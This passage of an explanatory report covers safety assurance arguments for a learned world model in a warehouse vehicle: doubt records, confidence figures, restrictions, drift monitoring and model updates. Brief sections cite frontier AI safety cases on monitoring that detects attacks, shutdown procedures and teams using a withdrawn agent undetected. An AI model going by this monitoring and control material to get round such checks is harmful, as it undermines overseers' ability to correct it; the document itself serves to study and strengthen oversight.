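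They propose calling a claim "true" or "false" only when strong knowledge supports the verdict, and "uncertain" otherwise. In their example, a machine-learning tool found cracks in photographs about as well as experts who looked at the same pictures. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure itself, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains "uncertain". Giving that claim a probability of 0.8 could have hidden the fact that nobody had compared the tool with a physical inspection. The warehouse's list of doubts has the same problem, since the 0.8 might come from a careful review or from a guess.

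Diemert and Weber give practical reasons why engineers seldom use quantitative methods. Readers may take a confidence of 0.93 to mean a 7% chance of failure, and nobody can say why 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not. The methods also require many inputs. One version of Dempster–Shafer theory needs four values for every item at the bottom of the argument and at least three more for every step.

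Bloomfield and Rushby answer that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a disastrous decision. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numbers contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because managers relied on risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. They recommend their figures for comparing arguments and deciding where to direct effort.

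*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reaches a similar conclusion after trying the older formulas, and gives an example of such a comparison. There, refuting a doubt about how quickly monitoring detects attacks would raise the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting one about the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 0.20. These inputs are also invented, but if the order is the same for all reasonable values, the developer knows which doubt to investigate first.

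A figure can also show what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the risk R₁ if the argument is correct with the risk R₂ without it, where P is confidence in the argument:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Suppose the warehouse model fails in 1 of every 1,000 episodes if the argument is right and in 20 if it is wrong. With P = 0.72, the expected rate is 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 20, or about 6.3 failures per 1,000. Of these, 5.6 come from the case where the argument is wrong, so the operator would learn more from testing the model after moving a few racks than from another month of tests in the old layout.

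## Reviewing the argument and deciding what the model may be used for

An author who marks a doubt as refuted may be mistaken, or may have picked the doubt because it was easy to refute. A reviewer therefore has to check the refutations before a manager decides what the warehouse vehicle may do. Some doubts will probably still be open at that point, but the manager can restrict the vehicle to some aisles, limit its speed or require extra safeguards instead of refusing approval.

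### What a reviewer looks for

A reviewer can start by asking what would follow if each doubt were true. Wrong camera positions would undermine the argument. The wrong supervisor's name in the test report would have no bearing on the model, so refuting that doubt adds no support. *Defeater Cards* warns of "defeater hacking", in which authors omit, misclassify or select doubts to make an argument look robust. The reviewer should also ask whether each check could have gone the other way. An assurance from the company that installed the cameras is weak evidence, because the company would almost certainly say they were accurate whether or not they were.

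One piece of evidence can refute several doubts, but a fault in it then reopens all of them. To find such dependencies, the reviewer can cross out each piece of evidence in turn and see which doubts return. Without the camera record, doubts 1 and 3 return, and so does doubt 4 if the operator used the cameras to measure how crowded each test episode was. In that case, three of the four refutations depend on the check of the cameras, so that check deserves more of the reviewer's time than any other item.

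*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists untreated hazards and personal bias among the deficiencies to look for, and notes that engineers often deal with doubts only implicitly. If an engineer settles a doubt privately, reviewers have nothing to review. Recording the doubt only as "not credible" is not much better, because it gives no reason. A reviewer can check a reason such as "the floor stays dry because the loading doors are closed in winter" by visiting the building.

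Unrecorded assumptions are harder to spot. For each inference, the reviewer can ask what has to stay the same for it to hold. An inference from the December tests might depend on people looking the same to the cameras in January, when some will be wearing bulky coats.

BlackBerry QNX tries to make confirmation bias useful by asking its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe. Reviewers could likewise write the strongest case they can that version 3.1 fails too often. This should work better if they don't also have to refute that case before a delivery date.

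### A card for each doubt

Reviewers can check a judgment only if somebody recorded it. *Defeater Cards*, from a team at Iowa State University, proposes a standard record for each doubt. The team drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and its own experience, and arranged them under six questions. The paper's main example is a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and must detect and avoid other aircraft.

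| Part of the card | What it records | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | Version 1.0, March 2025, open |
| What? | The affected claim or evidence, the doubt, its source | When sensors disagree, the drone alternates between "avoid" and "ignore"; simulated trials and real flights revealed this |
| Why? | Reasons for raising or dismissing the doubt, assumptions, severity | Extra sensors should provide redundancy, but badly calibrated ones can reinforce each other's errors; severity is moderate to high |
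| Who? | Automated tools used, reviewers' expertise | No tools; experts in safety, machine perception and drone regulation |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | Glare or partial cloud; 15% of 100 test missions; operational testing |
| Where? | Component, operating conditions | Detect-and-avoid system, in daytime with mixed visibility |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, evidence that they work, limitations, residual risks | Stop the camera pointing near the sun; not possible on every airframe; the drone may still miss aircraft, so it needs cautious alerts and a way to descend or land quickly |
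| Comments | Anything else | None |

A reviewer can see from the example card that the mitigation addresses only part of the doubt. The card's description of the doubt mentions radar clutter and partly hidden aircraft, but the mitigation only keeps the camera away from the sun. Cards also need checking, because this one links the doubt to claim C3.2, while the paper's text links it to claim G1.2.

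The evidence that cards improve reviews is thin. The team filled in cards for the drone and for a program made of DNA molecules, and published 12 more from seven systems. It left user studies to future work, so nobody knows whether reviewers find more mistakes with cards. The template has 24 fields, so an argument with 100 doubts would need 2,400 entries, although software could fill in most of the metadata. The operator could begin with full cards for open doubts, dismissed doubts and any doubt that would overturn the claim.

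### Eliminative arguments in practice

The best-documented eliminative argument concerns the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27 km particle accelerator. A single beam has the energy of an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, and a protection system has to remove unstable beams within 400 microseconds. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues) describes how four engineers built an assurance case for this system from public documents. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues) later reported how much effort the case took and what problems building it uncovered.

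The case has 506 nodes, 105 of them doubts, and took 91.9 workdays. The engineers judged 102 of the doubts relevant and three irrelevant. Three senior CERN experts agreed about all 102 but also considered two of the other three relevant. They turned three claims into doubts and added one new doubt. The engineers had therefore identified 102 of 108 relevant doubts, or 94%, with no false alarms. Ten of the confirmed doubts had no detailed answer in the documents the engineers had used.

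These results are encouraging but easy to overstate. The ten doubts were missing from public documents, but CERN's engineers may have considered them. The 94% covers only doubts that somebody thought of, so it does not measure how complete the list was. The collider had also been running for years, and Viger and colleagues expect worse results for less mature systems. Three of the four engineers worked for a company that specializes in assurance cases and developed the software they used.

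Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. A warehouse operator would have to compare the costs itself, because 92 workdays might cost more than the forecasting model.

The CERN case also shows that the label "residual" can mislead a manager. Millet and colleagues use it for unresolved doubts that are considered acceptable, and call a doubt "undeveloped" if no resolution is available. But the engineers also marked doubts as residual when they found no supporting evidence in the public documents. CERN's experts then pointed to further public information that answered two of the nine residual doubts. A manager who sees the label should ask who accepted the doubt and why.

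Before the CERN case, Diemert and Joyce reported in 2020 on seven industrial systems: four in cars, two in rail and one in industrial control. The arguments for these systems had between 14 and 513 nodes. According to Viger and colleagues, Diemert and Joyce found that the method increased confidence and helped independent assessors. But their lessons were informal, and the complete arguments are not public.

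None of these studies compares eliminative arguments with ordinary assurance cases. In *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, Rees explains that methods are hard to compare because so few large cases are public, and offers the CERN case for that purpose. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which separate teams used the two methods on the same system.

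The closest case involving machine learning, in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, has 317 nodes and covers an adaptive cruise control system that uses radar and machine learning to keep a safe distance. One AI-generated doubt was that the system's effectiveness is uncertain because nobody had analysed its internal workings. As it stands, this doubt is too general to refute. Viger and colleagues mention two other published cases for machine-learned components, one in an emergency braking system and one in an autonomous vehicle. Both follow a different framework, AMLAS, and neither includes a measurement of its own cost or effectiveness.

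### Which doubt to resolve first

A review may produce more doubts than the operator can investigate at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends starting with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, such as those about a reasoning step. Next come doubts that would require the largest changes to the system or the argument if they proved true, because such changes could make other work useless. For the remaining doubts, the study calculates a score:

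score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Here "probability" is the chance that the doubt is justified, "impact" is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, and w₁ to w₃ are weights chosen by the team. In the study's cyberattack example, the doubt about slow detection has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. With all weights set to 1, it scores 1.38. The doubt about the shutdown procedure, with values of 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, scores 0.85, so the team would investigate the doubt about detection first.

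Because the formula adds probability and impact, it can give high priority to a doubt that has no impact. If such a doubt had a probability of 0.9 and required the same effort as the detection doubt, it would score 1.5 and rank above it. The study acknowledges that probability dominates its example and advises teams to test different weights. It also assumes that the doubts are independent, although one investigation may settle several of them.

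Both open warehouse doubts concern the step from the tests to actual use, so both belong in the group to resolve first. Within that group, the score puts doubt 5, about changes to the building, ahead of doubt 6, about missing doubts. If the chance that the warehouse has changed is 0.1, the impact of ruling this out is 0.08 and the effort is 0.1, doubt 5 scores 1.8. With values of 0.2, 0.13 and 0.8, doubt 6 scores only 0.41. Doubt 6 might otherwise come first, because a newly discovered doubt could require a new branch of the argument, but the score's order is better here because the operator can inspect the racks while it arranges the outside review.

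### Which doubts can remain

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the risk they pose, taking into account both the chance that somebody misjudged them and the worst that could then happen:

- *Significant*: a single doubt exceeds the acceptable risk. It does not qualify as residual, and somebody has to eliminate or mitigate it.
- *Minor*: a single doubt is below the limit, but many of them together might exceed it.
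- *Manageable*: a group of minor doubts is below the limit in both number and combined severity.
- *Negligible*: even many doubts of this kind are below the limit together.

The only doubts that may remain at the final assessment are negligible ones and minor ones that are manageable as a group. Whether the minor doubts are manageable depends partly on how many there are. If each could add as much as 0.01 failures per 1,000 warehouse episodes, ten could add 0.1 and a hundred could add 1, the entire limit in the claim.

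Doubt 5 is significant until somebody inspects the racks. Doubt 6 is harder to classify because nobody can estimate the consequences of an unidentified problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports the same difficulty with novel cyberattacks. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for every residual doubt, but the study found no method in the framework for making one, and the risk of an unknown attack is especially hard to assess. The study suggests putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to cope with whatever goes wrong.

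Some doubts call for a safeguard because further evidence would not settle them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists its doubts in a table with their status and severity. One is that continued use of an AI agent may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. The table marks this doubt as open, high in severity, and not solvable by more evidence or better arguments. Many doubts that would be fatal to an argument based only on the AI's lack of ability are less serious for the paper's argument, because it also relies on controls.

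### Restrictions short of refusal

*Defeater Cards* lists possible responses to a doubt, including limits on the conditions of use, changes to the design, and contingency procedures. Four restrictions seem most useful for a world model.

Narrowing the domain excludes the places where a doubt applies. If an inspection finds that staff moved racks only in the loading bay, the operator can keep the vehicle out of the bay. But the operator still needs enough evidence from the remaining aisles alone. Suppose 1,841 of the 4,603 successful test episodes took place in those aisles. A model that fails in 1 of every 1,000 episodes there would pass all 1,841 by luck about 16% of the time, compared with 1% for the full test. The operator would need another 2,762 successes in those aisles to bring that chance back down to 1%.

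A shorter forecast gives people less time to do something unexpected, but the vehicle must be able to stop sooner. Suppose the vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 m/s every second. From 1.5 m/s it stops in 1.8 seconds, within the two-second forecast. With a one-second forecast, it could drive no faster than 0.7 m/s.

A wider safety margin allows for larger errors. If the planner requires 2 m of predicted clearance instead of 1.5 m, a person can be 1 m from their predicted position and still have 1 m of space. In a 4 m aisle, however, a vehicle 1 m wide could pass only people standing within 1 m of the opposite rack. A wider margin also does not protect a person whom the model fails to predict at all.

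An independent fallback protects people even if the forecast is wrong. A laser scanner on the vehicle could trigger the brakes whenever something is close ahead, without using the model or the ceiling cameras. It is the best response to doubt 6 because it can work whatever caused the bad forecast. However, the vehicle travels about 1.6 m before it stops from 1.5 m/s, so the scanner cannot protect someone who steps out closer than that. At 0.7 m/s, the stopping distance is under 0.5 m.

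Slowing the vehicle or widening its margin also changes which actions the planner selects. That reopens doubt 4, because the December tests covered the planner's earlier choices. The operator has to repeat that comparison before relying on the old results.

### Comparing the options

The risk formula from the previous section, R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, can also compare restrictions. Suppose the vehicle has 200 independent encounters a day, or 18,000 in 90 days, and one wrong forecast in ten puts it on course to hit someone. If the argument is right and the model fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, there would be 18 wrong forecasts and 1.8 collision courses. If the argument is wrong and the model fails in 20, there would be 360 wrong forecasts and 36 collision courses. With confidence P = 0.72 in the argument,

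R = 0.72 × 1.8 + 0.28 × 36 ≈ 11.4

The table shows how many collision courses would remain unstopped under different arrangements. All the inputs are invented.

| Arrangement | P | Unstopped collision courses in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Present argument, no fallback | 0.72 | 11.4 |
| Better search for missing doubts | 0.85 | 6.9 |
| Complete certainty that the argument is right | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Scanner that stops 99% of collision courses | 0.72 | 0.11 |
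| Racks confirmed unchanged, speed limited to 0.7 m/s, scanner stops 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.009 |

Even if the argument were completely certain, we would still expect nearly two collision courses in three months. The scanner reduces the risk far more than a better argument would. But its figures assume that it works as well when the forecast is wrong as when it is right. If dark clothing makes people hard for both the cameras and the scanner to detect, the two will tend to fail together and the real risk will be higher.

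Restrictions also work only if people follow them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists a related doubt, that teams no longer allowed to use the agent might keep using it undetected. In the cyberattack example of *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, decision-makers fail to follow the shutdown procedure because of pressure to keep the system online, and the paper proposes an independent authority as a remedy. In the warehouse, software should enforce the speed limit, and the manager responsible for delivery times should not be able to lift it.

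Given these numbers, the operator should not use the model as the only protection for people. The operator could allow the arrangement in the last row once somebody has inspected the racks, compared the slower planner's choices with the tests and measured how often the scanner fails. Doubt 6 would remain, and the operator could accept it only if a chance of about 1% in three months is below its limit for a collision at 0.7 m/s. It should set that limit before calculating the risk, so that the result does not influence the limit.

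## Keeping the argument valid when the world or the model changes

Suppose somebody inspects the warehouse racks on 2 January and finds that they haven't moved since December. This refutes doubt 5, about changes to the building, so the map's score rises to 5|6 and the vehicle starts work with its restrictions in place. On 10 February staff move a row of racks to make room for a delivery, and nobody tells the people who keep the file. The score in the file is still 5|6, although the vehicle now drives in a layout that no test covered.

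This is an example of temporal drift, a change that happens after the operator has gathered the evidence. It can occur in the environment, in the questions put to the model or in the model itself.

### Five kinds of drift

| What changes | Warehouse example | Doubts it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Workers put on bulky winter coats | 4 (coverage of the tests), and 2 (scoring) if the cameras track coats less accurately |
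| Dynamics | A new floor coating makes forklifts slide further when they brake | 5 (changes to the warehouse) |
| Questions | An update lets the planner compare 10,000 plans instead of 100 | 4 |
| Effects of the system itself | Staff learn that the vehicle always stops, and start walking in front of it | 4 and 5 |
| Model | The supplier delivers version 3.2 | 1 (ordinary tests), 3 (hidden people) and 4 |

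When the inputs change, the model receives scenes that it rarely or never received before, but the same scene and action still lead to the same outcome. When the dynamics change, a scene can look exactly as it did in December, yet the same action can lead to a different outcome. Comparing new camera images with old ones could therefore reveal the coats but not the floor coating.

A new model version does not affect the cameras, so doubt 2 remains refuted. Doubt 4 returns because version 3.2 will score some plans differently, so the planner will select different ones.

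The system's own effects on the world are easy to forget because nobody chooses them. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that an effective model should change the world around it, which would make some drift a sign of success. Feedback can also hide an error. If the model wrongly predicts people in the loading bay, the planner avoids the bay, and the vehicle never collects the records that would correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues treat feedback and updating as a separate stage of the working cycle partly because errors can persist through updates.

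### Why the count does not fall as evidence ages

Once the racks have moved, the argument has lost far more than one sixth of its support, although an up-to-date score would drop by only one, to 4|6. Both test logs support the claim only through the inference rule that doubt 5 undercuts, so neither log supports it now, even though doubts 1 and 3 stay refuted.

The score drops to 4|6 only if somebody edits the map, because the score contains no dates. Somebody has to update a probability too. In the earlier calculation, confidence in the argument was 0.80 with the racks confirmed unchanged. If there is a 1% chance each week that staff will move a rack, confidence should fall to about 0.70 after 13 weeks without another inspection (0.80 × 0.99¹³), but a manager who reads the original figure at the end of March will still see 0.80.

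How much evidence the operator loses can depend on when it last checked. Suppose somebody knocks a ceiling camera out of position in February. The December logs are unaffected, but every episode scored after the knock is suspect. If nobody knows when the camera moved, the operator has to discard all the scores since the last camera check. At 200 scored episodes a day, this could mean 6,000 episodes with monthly checks, but at most 1,400 with weekly ones.

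### Giving each refutation an expiry date

One remedy is to let refutations lapse unless somebody renews them. For each one, the operator writes down the conditions it depends on, the date after which it no longer counts, and how somebody will monitor the conditions. For the warehouse, the entries might look like this:

| Doubt | The refutation lapses if | Valid for at most | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
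| 1 and 3: failures in ordinary or staged tests | the model version or its sensors change | until 31 March | software checks the version whenever the vehicle starts |
| 2: wrong positions in scoring | a camera moves | 7 days | weekly comparison with a laser scanner |
| 4: gaps in coverage | the planner or speed limit changes, or over 1% of questions fall outside the tested combinations | until 31 March | a log of the planner's questions |
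| 5: changes to the warehouse | a rack stands more than 0.2 m from its place on the floor plan | 7 days | weekly inspection |

The operator accepted Doubt 6, that the list may be missing doubts, without refuting it, so it has no refutation that could lapse. The operator should reconsider that decision whenever an incident has a cause that is not on the list.

A lapsed refutation counts as an open doubt until somebody renews it. If the person who inspects the racks goes on holiday, doubt 5 reopens after a week, even if nothing has moved. This is inconvenient, but without this rule a forgotten inspection would look the same in the file as a successful one.

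The operator must also plan what happens when a condition fails. If a rack has moved, software could keep the vehicle out of the affected aisles until the model has passed enough new tests there. If the failure rate appears to have risen, the vehicle could stop everywhere. The plan should name who may restart the vehicle and what evidence they need. Without a plan, a busy manager will be tempted to dismiss the alarm as a fluke.

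### Assurance cases that change over time

An assurance case describes what people knew on a particular day, such as the day they submitted it to a regulator. Diemert and colleagues designed their incremental assurance pattern for cases that gain evidence afterwards. The person writing the case starts with a doubt and lists all the evidence that might resolve it, including evidence that does not exist yet. They then write several inference rules for how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify, so the case includes a plan for strengthening it.

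One question in their air traffic control example is whether the simulations covered enough operating conditions. Simulation scripts based on real operations justify only low confidence that they did. An analysis showing that the scripts also cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise this to high confidence, but it is marked as unavailable. The low confidence limits every claim that depends on this one, so the case cannot show with high confidence that the system handles an arriving aircraft whose identification code another aircraft is already using.

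For the warehouse, one rule might assign moderate confidence based on the December tests and a current rack inspection. Another might raise it to high after 60 days of monitored driving without an alarm. The pattern also lets counter-evidence, such as a field report of misbehavior, reduce confidence. It has no expiry dates, but the operator can add them by changing a lapsed item from "OK" to "UNA", the mark for unavailable evidence. A rule for the remaining evidence then gives the lower grade.

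*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with coining the term "dynamic safety case" for the broader idea of maintaining a safety argument throughout a system's life. Safety performance indicators are measurements that can show when a safety claim no longer holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them, but according to the paper, no known published argument pattern focused on their use. In the warehouse, the number of failures per 1,000 scored episodes would be an indicator for the top claim, and the share of planner questions outside the tested combinations would be one for doubt 4. Deliveries per hour would not be a safety indicator, because no claim in the argument depends on them.

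### A test that can run every day

An ordinary statistical test doesn't suit daily monitoring. If each day's test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days is about 60%. The operator needs a test whose total chance of a false alarm stays at 1% no matter how often anyone checks the result.

A running likelihood ratio has this property. It compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far: 0.001, the limit in the claim, and 0.003, a rate the operator wants to detect. The ratio starts at 1, and after each scored episode the operator multiplies it by

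- 0.003 / 0.001 = 3 if the forecast failed
- 0.997 / 0.999 ≈ 0.998 if it succeeded.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain such tests as bets against a model. The bettor starts with one coin and stakes everything on each episode. If the true failure rate is 0.001, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997 / 0.999) = 1

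so the bettor does not gain on average. At a lower failure rate, the bettor loses. Someone who cannot expect to gain is unlikely ever to become rich, and a theorem called Ville's inequality makes this precise. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, even if the test runs forever. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) uses the same threshold to detect changes in the images given to a classifier.

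Now suppose the failure rate is 0.003 from the first day of the test. The logarithm of the ratio then grows per episode by an average of

0.003 × ln 3 + 0.997 × ln(0.997 / 0.999) ≈ 0.001298

The ratio reaches 100 when its logarithm reaches ln 100 ≈ 4.605, and 4.605 / 0.001298 is about 3,550 episodes. The alarm always comes on a failed forecast, which triples the ratio, so the ratio usually overshoots 100. A ratio just below 100 can jump almost to 300, and ln 300 / 0.001298 is about 4,400 episodes. The average delay is therefore between 3,550 and 4,400 scored episodes, or 18 to 22 days at 200 episodes a day, and 11 to 13 forecasts fail in that time.

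Three weeks is a long time for the vehicle to drive at triple the permitted failure rate before the alarm. If one wrong forecast in ten puts it on course to hit someone, that will happen about once in those three weeks. The monitor can show that the argument has failed, but the vehicle still needs the independent scanner to stop it.

The delay depends strongly on the size of the change. If the rate jumps to 20 in 1,000, the same test raises an alarm after 230 to 285 episodes on average, a little over a day. If it rises only to 1.5 in 1,000, the claim is false but the alarm may never come, because a bet on a tripled rate tends to lose money at any rate below about 1.8 in 1,000. The operator can split the initial coin between several bets, each on a different failure rate, and add up the winnings without losing the 1% guarantee. Kurečka and colleagues split theirs between 300 bets. With three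 equal shares, the bet on 3 in 1,000 has to multiply its stake by 300 instead of 100 if the others win nothing, which delays the alarm by about four days.

The guarantee also requires the chance of failure to be at most 0.001 in every episode, given what has happened so far. If the failure rate is 0.0005 in the aisles and 0.005 in the loading bay, the overall rate may satisfy the claim, but a week of work mostly in the bay could cause an alarm. The test also requires checking whether each forecast was right, so a warehouse without ceiling cameras could not use it. The method of Timans and colleagues, which monitors any bounded measure of loss, likewise requires the true outcome after each decision.

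### When the change comes later

A change in the middle of the test takes longer to detect, because the ratio shrank while the failure rate was low. Suppose the failure rate is exactly 0.001 for the first 30 days. By then, after 6,000 episodes, the logarithm of the ratio averages about −5.4, so the ratio is typically around 0.004 and has to rise from there to 100. If the failure rate then increases to 0.003, the alarm takes another 39 to 43 days on average.

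A better model makes the delay even longer. If there were no failures in those 30 days, the delay would be 64 to 68 days. The claim covers only 90 days, so it would probably expire before the alarm came.

One solution is to divide the coin into 13 equal parts and start a new test with one part each week. The operator adds up all the parts, including those not yet bet, and raises the alarm when the total reaches 100. The total chance of a false alarm is still at most 1%. If a change coincides with the start of one of these tests, the part bet in that test must grow by a factor of at most 1,300 to raise the alarm, which takes no more than 32 days on average. Earlier good results no longer delay the alarm.

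Engineers also use a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which never lets the evidence for a change fall below its starting level, so good periods do not build up a deficit. However, it loses the lifetime guarantee, because an unchanged system keeps getting new chances to trigger a false alarm and eventually will. The operator then has to choose how often false alarms are tolerable.

### Watching inputs as well as failures

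Changes in inputs are often quicker to detect than changes in the failure rate, because they can show up in many episodes while failures are rare. In the earlier stock-taking example, people kneel in 1 of every 100 episodes instead of 1 in 1,000. This adds almost 2 failures per 1,000, close to the increase in the calculation above. A likelihood ratio that counts kneeling people instead of failures would reach 100 after 330 to 490 encounters on average, so the operator would detect the change in about two days instead of three weeks.

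But such an alarm does not show that the model has become less accurate. When the weather turns cold and everyone puts on a coat, a monitor that checks clothing would raise an alarm almost at once, even if the model tracked coats perfectly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore recommends a warning only when a change significantly increases a chosen measure of risk. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but the warning comes only after the model has started to fail. A vehicle that drives among people should have both kinds of monitor. An input alarm could trigger a few staged tests with people in coats, and a failure alarm could stop the vehicle.

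A monitor that tracks only totals can also miss errors that cancel out. Kurečka and colleagues describe an agent that moves left or right along a line. Its model predicts that each move succeeds 75% of the time, but wind raises this to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent goes left and right equally often, the overall success rate is still 75%, and a monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities can't detect the wind. When the agent mostly moved left, a monitor that also used the agent's position detected the wind after about 350 steps, compared with about 2,100 for one that tested each position separately. Likewise, the warehouse's failure count could stay the same if failures rose in the loading bay and fell in the aisles.

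Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 combinations of environment and model, and no monitor exceeded its permitted rate of false alarms. But they used conventional probabilistic models with a limited number of states, and they suggest learned world models only as a future application.

### Detecting drift from the model's own errors

Researchers have tested other drift detectors directly on learned world models. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applied a CUSUM test to the prediction error of DreamerV3, an agent that controlled a simulated walking robot. In all three runs, the test raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity suddenly doubled, with no earlier false alarms. The test compared each error with recent ones so that gradual changes during learning would not trigger it. For the same reason, it could miss a model that slowly gets worse, for example as dust collects on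 a camera lens.

Prediction error can fall when something breaks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, studied faults that change how a robot carries out its commands. A weak motor moves the robot less, and smaller movements can be easier to predict, so the model may appear more accurate. For the mildest faults they tested, a monitor based on total error scored between 0.44 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

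Their own method identifies the fault that would best explain the difference between the predicted and observed outcomes. They tested it on a real robot arm by turning the base joint 10 degrees without the joint's sensor registering the change. The method estimated the turn at 10.1 degrees from the camera images. Correcting for this reduced the arm's error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about as good as correcting for the true fault. However, the method relies on a list of possible faults, which would not include an obstacle in the robot's way.

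Li and colleagues also prove a limit that matters for any monitor of this kind. If a model's errors vary from one recording session to the next, no amount of data from a single session can reveal a fault smaller than that variation. The remedy is to also record normal behavior in that session for comparison. A warehouse could do something similar by staging a few standard episodes each morning.

### Models that keep learning

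Experiments show that letting a world model adapt to every change by itself can help a great deal but can also make the model worse. *AdaJEPA* (2026), which updates a world model after each action, concludes that such models should keep training in use instead of staying frozen.

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the dynamics of four simulated environments in two ways each and let a model learn from 500 new episodes. Its prediction error fell by 83% on average, and planning improved after all eight changes. Each change was permanent, so the experiments do not show what would happen if the old conditions returned.

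*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) points out that a model trained only on the outcomes of its own actions can remain wrong about actions it didn't take. Its method, OpTTA, therefore also adjusts the model so that it predicts the planner's candidate plans will come closer to the goal. Adapting only the component that predicts the next state raised planning success under changed conditions by an average of 13.5 percentage points with OpTTA, compared with 6.9 with AdaJEPA's approach. But in a task with two rooms and distorted images, success fell from 61.0% without adaptation to 57.6% with AdaJEPA's approach and 57.2% with OpTTA.

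OpTTA is also a problem for an accuracy argument because it deliberately makes the model more optimistic, and optimistic errors are the ones a planner exploits. This may be acceptable for a robot that can try a bad plan and learn from it, but a warehouse vehicle cannot safely learn by trial and error that it was too optimistic about a person's path.

Li and colleagues compared five adaptation methods, including these three, on robots with faulty controls. The best gained only 2.3 points over a frozen model, and the other four did worse than the frozen model on both tasks. Some adaptation also reduced success when there was no fault, by up to 6.6 points. Their own method left the model frozen and corrected the commands, which raised success in a block-pushing task from 65.0% to 86.2%, close to the 87.3% without a fault. They suggest that the other methods may have done poorly because they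 tried to learn a simple motor fault by adjusting a large network with too few examples. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the faults were the kind it was designed to find. The comparison also allowed fewer rounds of replanning than the other methods normally use.

Deleting old data is another possible response to a change, but doing so automatically can do harm even when the alarm is correct. After gravity doubled, Yang's walking robot never recovered if it kept training on all its old experience. When it discarded most of that experience, its average score in the later part of the run was 459, compared with 256 when it kept everything. After a milder increase in gravity, the robot with its full memory returned to about 900, while the one that discarded data reached only about 716.

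Learning systems can be especially bad at dropping a rule that no longer applies. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had language models learn the hidden rules of a business database and write them down as a world model. The researchers then changed one rule, added another and removed a third. All three language models handled the change and the addition, but none dropped the removed rule, even though each had tried an action that used to trigger it and nothing had happened. After the removal, the updated world models scored 2.84 to 10.23 points lower than world models built from scratch. The procedure did not check for expected effects that failed to appear. A warehouse operator should therefore also look for things that have stopped happening, such as workers stepping aside when the vehicle approaches.

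*EvoBelief* (2026) similarly found that an agent needed active experiments to learn the hidden rules of a grid world where the key to a door changed without warning. A warehouse can't experiment freely on its staff, but it can stage episodes for such experiments.

### Updates and rollback

An update can damage abilities the model already had. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) tested world models on earlier tasks as they learned new ones, and most of the comparison models became less accurate on the earlier tasks. An update can also break components that nobody changed. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) froze a policy that had mastered one task while its world model continued to train on another. In three runs, the policy scored 0, 0 and 0.07 on its old task, where a trained policy had reached 0.96. It depended on the model's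 internal states, whose meaning had changed.

A model that updates itself after every action also has no fixed version to test. Even weekly updates are too frequent for the warehouse, where a full test of 4,603 episodes takes 23 days. The operator could instead make a claim about the updating procedure, for example that fewer than 1 in 100 updates produce an unacceptable model. By the same reasoning as for the forecasts, supporting this claim would require 459 independent updates, all acceptable. Testing each with 4,603 episodes would take about 2.1 million in total, which is realistic only in a simulator, and the simulator would need its own accuracy argument.

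It is more practical to keep version 3.1 frozen while the supplier trains version 3.2 separately. The new version can first run in the background, where the operator scores its forecasts but the planner doesn't use them. This reveals many faults without risk. But the planner still chooses actions using version 3.1, so the background test doesn't show how well version 3.2 forecasts the results of the plans it would lead the planner to choose. The operator needs a further trial in which the planner uses version 3.2, with the independent scanner active and people kept away at first.

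If the trial goes badly, the operator can return to version 3.1, provided it has kept the old model, planner and settings together. The original tests then refute doubts 1 and 3 again, but only for the conditions they covered. If the supplier trained version 3.2 because staff had moved the racks, going back restores a model that was tested in the old layout. In that case, the safe fallback is to stop the vehicle or keep it out of the changed aisles.
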